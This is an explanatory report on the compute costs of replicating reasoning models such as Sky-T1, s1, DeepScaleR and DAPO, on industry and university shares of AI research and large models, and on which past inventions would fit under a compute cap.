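NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, made *Sky-T1* (January 2025) by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 worked solutions. Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ, wrote the solutions, and the group threw out those with wrong answers. The Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above the 40.0% of o1-preview, an early version of o1. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often produced repetitive output.

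In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples. The group, mainly from Stanford, the University of Washington and Ai2, collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They dropped badly formatted items and most questions that an ordinary Qwen model could already answer, then chose examples from 50 subjects, favouring long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 7 GPU-hours, and the model scored 50.0% on AIME. Training on 1,000 random examples gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 GPU-hours. The 7 GPU-hours do not include writing and grading the solutions that the group did not use.

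Only 54% of the 1,000 solutions had the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples merely activated the ability. They also made the model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding "Wait" instead, after which the model often finds and corrects a mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%, though the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions.

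The choice of teacher model also matters. Like Sky-T1, the open model Bespoke-32B was trained on 17,000 examples, but its examples came from R1, and it scored 63.3%. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6%. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contain about 4 billion tokens, so each pass through them would take roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of this size, the model scored only 47%. Distillation is therefore the better choice for a group with access to a stronger model, but it isn't an option for the developer of the strongest model.

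### Reinforcement learning on small models

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models in *TinyZero*. They trained the models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check its own work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. The result shows that the method can work at very small scale, though only in one narrow game.

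Another Berkeley group, Luo, Tan and colleagues, trained a small model for competition maths. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training theirs, DeepScaleR, took 3,800. They started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and they limited it to short answers at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists 8 A100s for the first stage and 32 for the later ones.

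Two other projects tested how much the choice of model and algorithm mattered. SimpleRL-Zoo, by Weihao Zeng and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained ten open models, including Llama and Mistral models, and most improved. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used PPO instead of GRPO. It slightly exceeded DeepSeek's 47% on a Qwen model of the same size, in about a tenth of the training steps.

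In November 2025, the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, a model it had fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. The model scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. But it scored only 46.7% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%.

| Project | Group | Starting model | Method | Stated cost | AIME 2024 |
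|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Berkeley | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | $30 | not the target |
| Sky-T1 | Berkeley | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation from QwQ | $450 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Stanford and partners | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation from Gemini | 7 H100 GPU-hours | 56.7% |
| DeepScaleR | Berkeley | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning | $4,500 | 43.1% |
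| SimpleRL-Zoo | HKUST | Ten open models | Reinforcement learning | no price | varies by model |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun, Tsinghua | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | no price | 48.1% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Weibo | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | $7,800 | 80.3% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for both Sky-T1 and s1, scored 16.7% in one group's results and 26.7% in the other's. That gap is three questions, and Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by only one.

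### What the $450 leaves out

Sky-T1's price covers a single training run:

8 GPUs × 19 hours = 152 GPU-hours

152 GPU-hours × $2.96 = $450

At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.08 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run took roughly 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had trained the starting model, with its 32 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

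This is about 21,000 times as much as NovaSky's run and would cost $9.5 million at the same price and utilisation. The total still leaves out QwQ's training and the OpenAI model that NovaSky used to tidy up the solutions.

DeepScaleR's price omits even more compute. Its training took 3,800 GPU-hours, or at most about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is slightly above the limit for a small budget. But the Berkeley group started with a model that had already learned from R1, and by Epoch AI's estimate R1's training took about 3,000 times as much compute as DeepScaleR's.

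The $450 figure is a fair estimate of the cost of adding reasoning to a model that a group can download already trained. It leaves out the cost of training that starting model, so it is little help in estimating the cost of producing a reasoning model from scratch.

### Dr. GRPO and the length bias

Some groups that tried to reproduce R1 also improved the method. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found two biases in GRPO. They worked at Sea AI Lab, which had also developed zero-bubble pipelines, and at two universities in Singapore.

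The version of GRPO that DeepSeek first published divides each answer's contribution to an update by the answer's length in tokens. Suppose a 500-token answer and a 5,000-token answer are both wrong, and each has an advantage of −0.58. Each token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.00116, and each token in the long one gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers grow longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

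The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 if one answer is right and 0.5 if eight are, so the same difference in reward counts twice as much on the harder question. Very easy questions also get extra weight.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes both divisions. The advantage becomes

A_i = r_i − mean of the rewards

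and the program divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. The group then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight A100s, and it scored 43.3% on AIME. By the usual estimate, that run took 7 × 10^19 FLOP, well within a small budget.

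Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, and suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also describes the bias. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO only partly corrects it.

The bias in GRPO may have caused some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which got longer as its accuracy rose. Many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Nobody outside DeepSeek has retrained R1-Zero without the bias to find out how much of the growth it caused.

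### DAPO

A larger project at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, began with a failed replication. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had scored 47% with a model of the same size. They concluded that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and they closed the gap by adding changes one at a time.

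| Change | Purpose | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Avoids punishing sound but unfinished reasoning | 36% |
| Raise the upper clip limit | Lets unlikely tokens become likely faster | 38% |
| Reduce the reward gradually near the length limit | Discourages overlong answers | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | Removes the division by each answer's length | 42% |
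| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | Keeps only questions that the model can learn from | 50% |

The usual clip limit of 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% in a single update, but it doesn't restrain a token at 90%, whose cap would be 108%. Likely tokens therefore became ever more likely, until the model wrote nearly identical answers to the same question and training had few differences to learn from. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept the answers more varied.

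The project page for *DAPO* lists 128 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 148 TFLOP/s each, together they can do about 19,000 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's comparison run lasted over 10,000 steps, and DAPO needed half as many. At 16 steps per round of 8,192 answers, about 5,000 steps is roughly 310 rounds. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. DAPO was therefore probably a middle-budget project, even without counting the compute used for earlier versions.

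### Whether the models learned anything new

A low starting score can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question, but 7.9% with the instructions DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. After reinforcement learning, it reached about 40% either way. The gain was about 7 points with the question alone and about 32 with DeepSeek's instructions, and much of the larger gain was recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3's base model already generated text questioning its own answers before any reinforcement learning.

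Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They let each model try every problem many times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. By this measure, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but reduced the range of problems they could solve. Distillation expanded that range.

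Counting any right answer also rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft Research, therefore required the reasoning to be right as well. On that measure, the model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME however many attempts both had. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of their base models' solutions by hand and found sound reasoning in many of them.

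Longer training may also help a model gain new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia took the model that DeepScaleR had started from and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model often solved some puzzles that the original had failed every time. In maths, where the original was already strong, they found much less sign of new ability. This run provides the best evidence for new abilities, but it took about 16,000 H100 GPU-hours, or up to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far more than DeepScaleR used, and more than most of the low-budget groups could have afforded.

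### Random rewards and leaked questions

A group led from the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a selection of the MATH problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama models and Ai2's OLMo models.

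The group traced the effect to GRPO's clip limit, which holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones and so strengthens existing habits even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run, and is more accurate when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of its answers containing code from about two thirds to over 90%. In models without such a useful habit, the clip limit had nothing comparable to strengthen.

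Some of the questions had probably leaked into the model's training data as well. Mingqi Wu and colleagues, mainly at Fudan University, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. It could not do this with questions published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards improved the model, but training with random rewards did not.

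These findings suggest that a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence for a new method unless the same test includes random rewards or another family of models, though they do not show that reinforcement learning fails. This applies to most of the projects in the table. AIME 2024 took place in early February 2024, about seven months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model may have been trained on its questions. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test questions from their own training examples, but they could not remove any that the downloaded model had already learned. VibeThinker's 74.4% on AIME 2025 is more convincing because its starting model was released before that competition.

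### Knowing that it can be done

The groups also benefited from knowing that the method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because one success persuades others that the attempt is worth the effort. After o1 appeared, several companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks.

Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. Epoch seems to have assumed a V100 speed of about 31 TFLOP/s. At the chip's peak of 125 TFLOP/s, the estimate would be about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or twice AlphaFold 2's compute.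 Knowing that the problem was solvable probably saved the academics years of trying ideas that failed, but they still needed roughly as much compute for training. The groups that copied o1 and R1 needed far less because they could download most of the result.

Knowing what result is achievable also helps researchers get the details right. Yu and colleagues kept looking for improvements after reaching 30% because DeepSeek had reached 47%. Porian and colleagues had the same advantage when they corrected OpenAI's scaling law. The first group to try a method can't tell whether a poor result comes from the idea or the settings.

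The replications are therefore weak evidence that a small group could have discovered reasoning training. Most of them started from Qwen2.5 models, which came out in the same month as o1-preview, so nobody could have run the same experiments much earlier. Weaker models were available, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model solved enough problems in eight attempts to give reinforcement learning correct answers to reward. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters barely improved until the group gave it more maths pretraining. A small laboratory in early 2024 might have seen a similarly modest gain, and without o1 as proof that the method could work, it would have had little reason to persist.

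## Industry and university shares of deep learning research

The inventions described so far all became well known, so they may not be typical of the field. Other researchers have sorted much larger sets of papers and models by where their authors worked. They found that universities write most of the papers, but companies train nearly all of the largest models.

### Papers at the major conferences

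Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and the rest covered other areas of computer science. They treated 2012 as the turning point because that year AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, unexpectedly won ImageNet, a major image-recognition contest.

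Before 2012, companies took part in AI conferences about as much as in non-AI conferences. Afterwards, their share of papers rose at all ten AI conferences but did not rise consistently at the others. To estimate how much of this rise came from deep learning, Ahmed and Wahed combined the non-AI conferences into an artificial comparison group whose trend matched that of the AI conferences up to 2012. Their estimate is the gap that opened between the AI conferences and this group after 2012.

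The table gives that effect in papers per AI conference per year. In the middle column, a group gets full credit for any paper with at least one author from that group. In the last column, each paper's authors share one credit.

| Group | Full credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
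| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The companies' gain is much smaller when credit for joint papers is shared, because most of the gain came from those papers. Papers written by companies alone rose by about 8 per conference per year, while papers written by companies and universities together rose by about 41. About 26 of those 41 had an author from a top-50 university.

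The estimates reflect everything that changed in AI after 2012, including salaries and investment as well as compute. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate compute by using OpenAI's figures for the most famous models of each year, but these give one number per year for all organisations, so they can't separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew over the same period. Their analysis of abstracts from one large AI conference is more informative. Authors at big technology companies and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more often than authors at universities ranked 301–500, who wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation.

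In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1.2 million publications from 25 areas of machine learning. They searched the abstracts for words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and counted them. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by university-only teams. The fall was 2.18% in machine translation, 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling. At the average rate, a university-only share of 70% would fall to about 68.8%.

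One weakness is the list of words, which includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard". These are names of company projects, so they would appear more often in company papers whatever hardware the authors used. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. But they measured how often authors wrote about computing, which is only a rough guide to how much computing those authors did.

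In more recent counts, universities still publish far more AI papers than industry. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 11.5% to industry and 12.4% to government institutions. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) examined AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The number they collected rose from 12,520 for 2021 to 44,832 for 2025, and academic institutions still produced the most.

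Maganur and Kejriwal also found fewer joint papers between universities and companies than there would be if authors chose their co-authors at random. This is weak evidence of a barrier between the sectors, since most people would write mainly with their own colleagues anyway. They used a language model to sort the institutions, and it classified 87 of 100 hand-checked records correctly before they added a step based on email addresses.

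### Who trains the largest models

Industry's lead is far greater in large models. Besiroglu and colleagues took 650 models notable for their results, historical importance or citations, and examined the 25% that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories produced about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams of only company researchers produced about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

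Ahmed and Wahed, with Neil Thompson of MIT, reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 article in *Science*. They reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of leading conference papers with at least one company author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models, using a list that Epoch AI maintains:

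| Developer | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI developed 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list does not cover the whole field.

Such a list credits whoever trained a model, even if someone else invented its methods. DeepSeek-V3 counts as an industry model, although its optimizer came from the University of Freiburg. FlashAttention and Muon are not models, so their inventors get no credit for them. A few large companies could dominate the list even if universities had invented every method they used.

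Joint work makes the categories harder to interpret. Only one model in the 2025 count came from academia alone, but Tsinghua University contributed to four. An author may also hold two posts. Ahmed and Wahed give the example of Yann LeCun, who at the time worked for both New York University and Facebook. Their shared-credit method splits his share of a paper equally between the two, regardless of where he did the work or who owned the chips.

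### Citations between the sectors

Citations give some idea of whose work researchers use. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) analysed 17,783 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. They traced the institutions behind about 467,000 of the works those papers cited.

Purely academic work received more than half of the citations from every kind of team, including teams of only company researchers. Industry's share has grown since deep learning took off around 2013, and company researchers cited other company papers most heavily around 2017, when Google published the transformer. Joint industry-university papers now receive about 30% of citations.

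Zhao and colleagues also found that the 642 papers that named computing hardware, such as GPUs, cited academic work less than papers that did not, even after adjusting for team size, number of references and year. This suggests that researchers doing heavy computing rely more on company methods. But the data end in 2022, before most of the growth in language models, and a paper can be cited for anything from a central idea to a minor comparison.

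Universities have also come to depend on models that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that studied or built on Google's BERT family of models. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the total. The researchers argue that most universities can't afford to train large models from scratch, so they adapt or examine existing ones. Most of the groups that copied reasoning models later did the same with Qwen.

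A company that releases a model therefore influences what universities study. It also receives free research on its own technology, which Besiroglu and colleagues give as one reason companies release models.

### How much hardware academics can use

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, teams with a company author at NeurIPS 2021 reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but many other company teams had no better hardware than academic teams.

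Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024. Only about one in ten had access to H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip. The group also measured how long existing models take to train on the kinds of hardware academics have. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using a little over a third of the original GPU time. By the usual formula, that run takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so a patient university group can go somewhat beyond a small compute budget.

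A sample of fifty people is too small to represent universities in general, and averages hide large differences between groups. RingAttention and DataComp-LM, for example, came from university groups that had far more than four GPUs because someone lent them hardware.

Governments have begun to provide hardware more systematically. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using computing time from public agencies and companies. The United Kingdom has a similar programme, the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. At roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s per chip, its total capacity is about 5.4 million TFLOP/s, more than twice that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

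Many projects share a machine like this, so each gets only a fraction of it. But if a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s applied to whoever owns the chips, a national computing centre would greatly exceed it. A government that wanted to limit company training runs and preserve university research would need separate rules for shared public machines, such as a limit on each project.

Besiroglu and colleagues want public programmes to favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on safety and on how models reach their answers. If governments follow that advice, giving academics more compute may not produce many more efficiency innovations.

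### Inventions that companies don't publish

In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed saw AI as an exception to a long decline in the research that companies publish, but it may not remain one. Stanford HAI sorted the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year by sector. Industry produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing.

Part of that fall may reflect a move towards joint papers, which Stanford HAI counts separately. Google contributed to seven of the most-cited publications of 2024, so at least one of those seven was not industry-only. Recent papers are also still gathering citations, which could change the ranking.

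The evidence on disclosure is stronger. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest models, such as the number of parameters or the amount of training data.

Companies were already less open than universities before this. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. Academic-only teams released their code 81% of the time, and the fitted trend implies a rate of about 49% for company-only teams. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval running from 10% to 95% lower odds of release for company-only teams.

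Companies keep some recent inventions secret, so paper counts probably understate what they have invented since about 2022, and nobody outside those companies can say by how much. For example, OpenAI did not publish the training method behind o1, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and the universities that followed get the credit in a count of papers on reasoning models. The early cases are less affected because Google and Facebook published the transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and CCNet in detail.

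### Compute or hiring

Companies may lead because large amounts of compute make invention possible, or because they employ the people who would have invented things anywhere. A compute cap would reduce the number of inventions if compute is the main cause, but if hiring is the main cause, most of the inventors could still work, though on smaller experiments.

AlexNet is a good example of how hiring moved research from universities to companies. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton developed it at the University of Toronto and trained it on two GPUs. Krizhevsky later recalled that acquisition offers came "very quickly" after the ImageNet contest. Google bought their start-up in 2013, and after that, their papers counted at least partly as company research.

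Many others made the same move. A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by Ahmed and Wahed, found that large companies hired 180 AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. According to Stanford figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 41% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2011 and about 41% went to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia.

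The conference data also fit the hiring explanation fairly well. With shared credit, top-50 universities gained 18.3 papers per conference per year, nearly as many as the 46 large technology companies. The universities had much less hardware, but they had researchers who already understood deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed think skilled people mattered especially in this field because nobody fully understood why the methods worked, so newcomers could not learn them from papers alone.

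But top universities also have more computing equipment than lower-ranked universities, which lost ground after 2012. Compute also helps companies recruit, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A 2019 White House report, which Ahmed and Wahed quote, said that industry's computing facilities and data exert "a strong pull" on academic talent. A researcher who moves to Google for its chips gains both better hardware and better colleagues, and the effects of the two can't be separated in the counts.

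A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they gained access to more compute without changing jobs. Public compute programmes could provide such a test, particularly if they chose at random among equally good applications. Without one, the individual inventions are better evidence than the totals. The transformer took eight skilled people and one eight-GPU machine for its reported experiments, so hiring explains Google's success better than the size of its data centres does. But even excellent researchers could not have run DeepMind's scaling experiments or DeepSeek's R1-Zero at that scale on university hardware. Hiring seems to explain much of industry's lead in discovering methods, while compute explains more of its lead in validating them and training the largest models.

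## What small laboratories could still invent under a compute cap

If hiring explains much of industry's lead in discovering methods, many inventions should still be possible under a compute cap. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, found that about half of the past inventions he checked would have been possible under one. But he weighted every invention equally, and a group at MIT has since traced most of the efficiency gain to two changes that improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

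### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett drew up his list from the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models they built on. He included only methods that those models' developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. He also wrote to some of the inventors for compute figures. Nine of the 36 entries used a negligible number of operations, and 13 have no hardware figure.

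He then drew a line at various caps and counted the entries below it. A cap on operations at GPT-2's training compute and a cap on hardware at eight H100s would each have ruled out about half. Barnett applied the two kinds of cap separately, but a regulator could impose both. His table has enough detail to count the entries that pass each cap alone and both together:

| Cap | Entries with the figures needed | Entries that pass |
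|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's compute, 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 36 | 20, and one on the line |
| 10^21 FLOP | 36 | 18 |
| Eight H100s, about 8,000 TFLOP/s | 23 | 13, and one on the line |
| Five H100s, about 5,000 TFLOP/s | 23 | 13 |
| GPT-2's compute and eight H100s | 23 | 11, and two on the line |
| 10^21 FLOP and five H100s | 23 | 10 |

The two borderline entries are grouped-query attention, at 1.91 × 10^21 FLOP, and a pipeline method at exactly 8,000 TFLOP/s. GPT-2's compute is uncertain. The blog dynomight puts it at about 10^21 FLOP, based on several rough estimates, but moving the threshold there removes only two or three entries.

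Both caps together are much stricter than either alone. Only 11 to 14 of the 36 entries, roughly a third, would pass both. Thirteen entries have no hardware figure, but 12 of them exceed GPT-2's compute and so fail regardless. The other, SentencePiece, a Google program for splitting text into tokens, would almost certainly pass.

Barnett labels seven entries as university work and 29 as industry. Five of the seven university entries pass both caps. The exceptions are RingAttention, which needed too much hardware, and the DataComp-LM data work, which took too many operations. At most nine of the 29 industry entries pass. This fits the idea that university groups choose problems that suit the compute they have, though seven entries is a very small sample and the labels are rough.

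### Experiments have grown

The average over the whole list doesn't show how quickly compute use grew. Among entries that used a non-negligible amount of compute, operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on experiments must have risen too. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median invention of 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

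In his table, 13 of the 15 entries from before 2022 fit under a cap set at GPT-2's compute. Of the 21 entries from 2022 onward, seven fit and one is borderline. None of the eight from 2024 fits.

These results may understate what small laboratories could invent, because inventors tend to use the chips they have. Meta or DeepSeek produced seven of the eight entries from 2024, and both had thousands of chips and were preparing to train large models. Of the entries over the cap, DeepSeek's method of balancing experts without an extra loss exceeded it by the least, less than 50%. Barnett found that the number of operations rises with the hardware available, as one would expect if researchers run bigger tests because they can. Nobody has repeated the 2024 experiments with much less compute to see how many would still produce a clear result.

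Unreported failures, by contrast, would lower the count. If every project used ten times the compute reported in its paper, the number that fit under the cap at GPT-2's compute would fall from 20 to 15, assuming the negligible entries stay negligible. If every inventor could have managed with a tenth of the reported compute, 25 would fit. The count is fairly robust to large errors in the estimates because many of the inventions used far less compute than the cap allows.

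It is less robust to another omission. Barnett's figures leave out the compute used to train the existing models that LLM.int8() and grouped-query attention depended on. A cap in force from the beginning would have prevented the larger of those models from being trained.

### Most of the gain came from two changes

Barnett's list gives a slightly better activation function the same weight as the transformer. He suggests that future work should compare how much compute each invention took to develop with how much it saved. Gundlach and colleagues provide some of the data on savings.

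One set of experiments started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. RoPE reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original positional encoding, and AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the simplest optimizer. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. Judging by the individual replacements, going back to 2017-style components for the activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and schedule should have multiplied the compute needed by 3.55. When all four were changed at once, it rose by a factor of only 1.33, because the older components worked better with each other than with modern ones.

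They next compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network before 2017. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. To the best results they fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

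| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

With ten times the compute, the removable part of the loss falls by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the modern transformer, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the components added since 2017 help about equally at every size tested.

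Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. There the change from the LSTM to a transformer sized by OpenAI's scaling law is worth a factor of 352. DeepMind's correction to that law adds 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts that they took from other papers. The total is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, they measure shares in logarithms:

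log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues left out, could explain some of the difference.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the usual formula, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the extrapolation extends to about 65,000 times that much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still agreeing at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Shifting the curve in a different way, which also changes its fit to the measurements, widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million. The two changes account for most of the total across both ranges, so their 88% share is better supported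 than the total of 3,360.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap. Their LSTM had one layer and no attention, although the Montréal group had added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. Google's own translation results from 2017 supported at least a fivefold gain over the best rival single models, while the extrapolation gives a 77-fold gain for that year. The tasks differ, but part of the 77-fold gain probably comes from attention rather than from dropping recurrence.

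The factor of 3.7 rests on DeepMind's published constants, which Epoch AI later corrected. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4. This hardly affects the 88%, because the 352 is the transformer's whole gain divided by the scaling correction, so a smaller scaling correction gives the transformer more credit.

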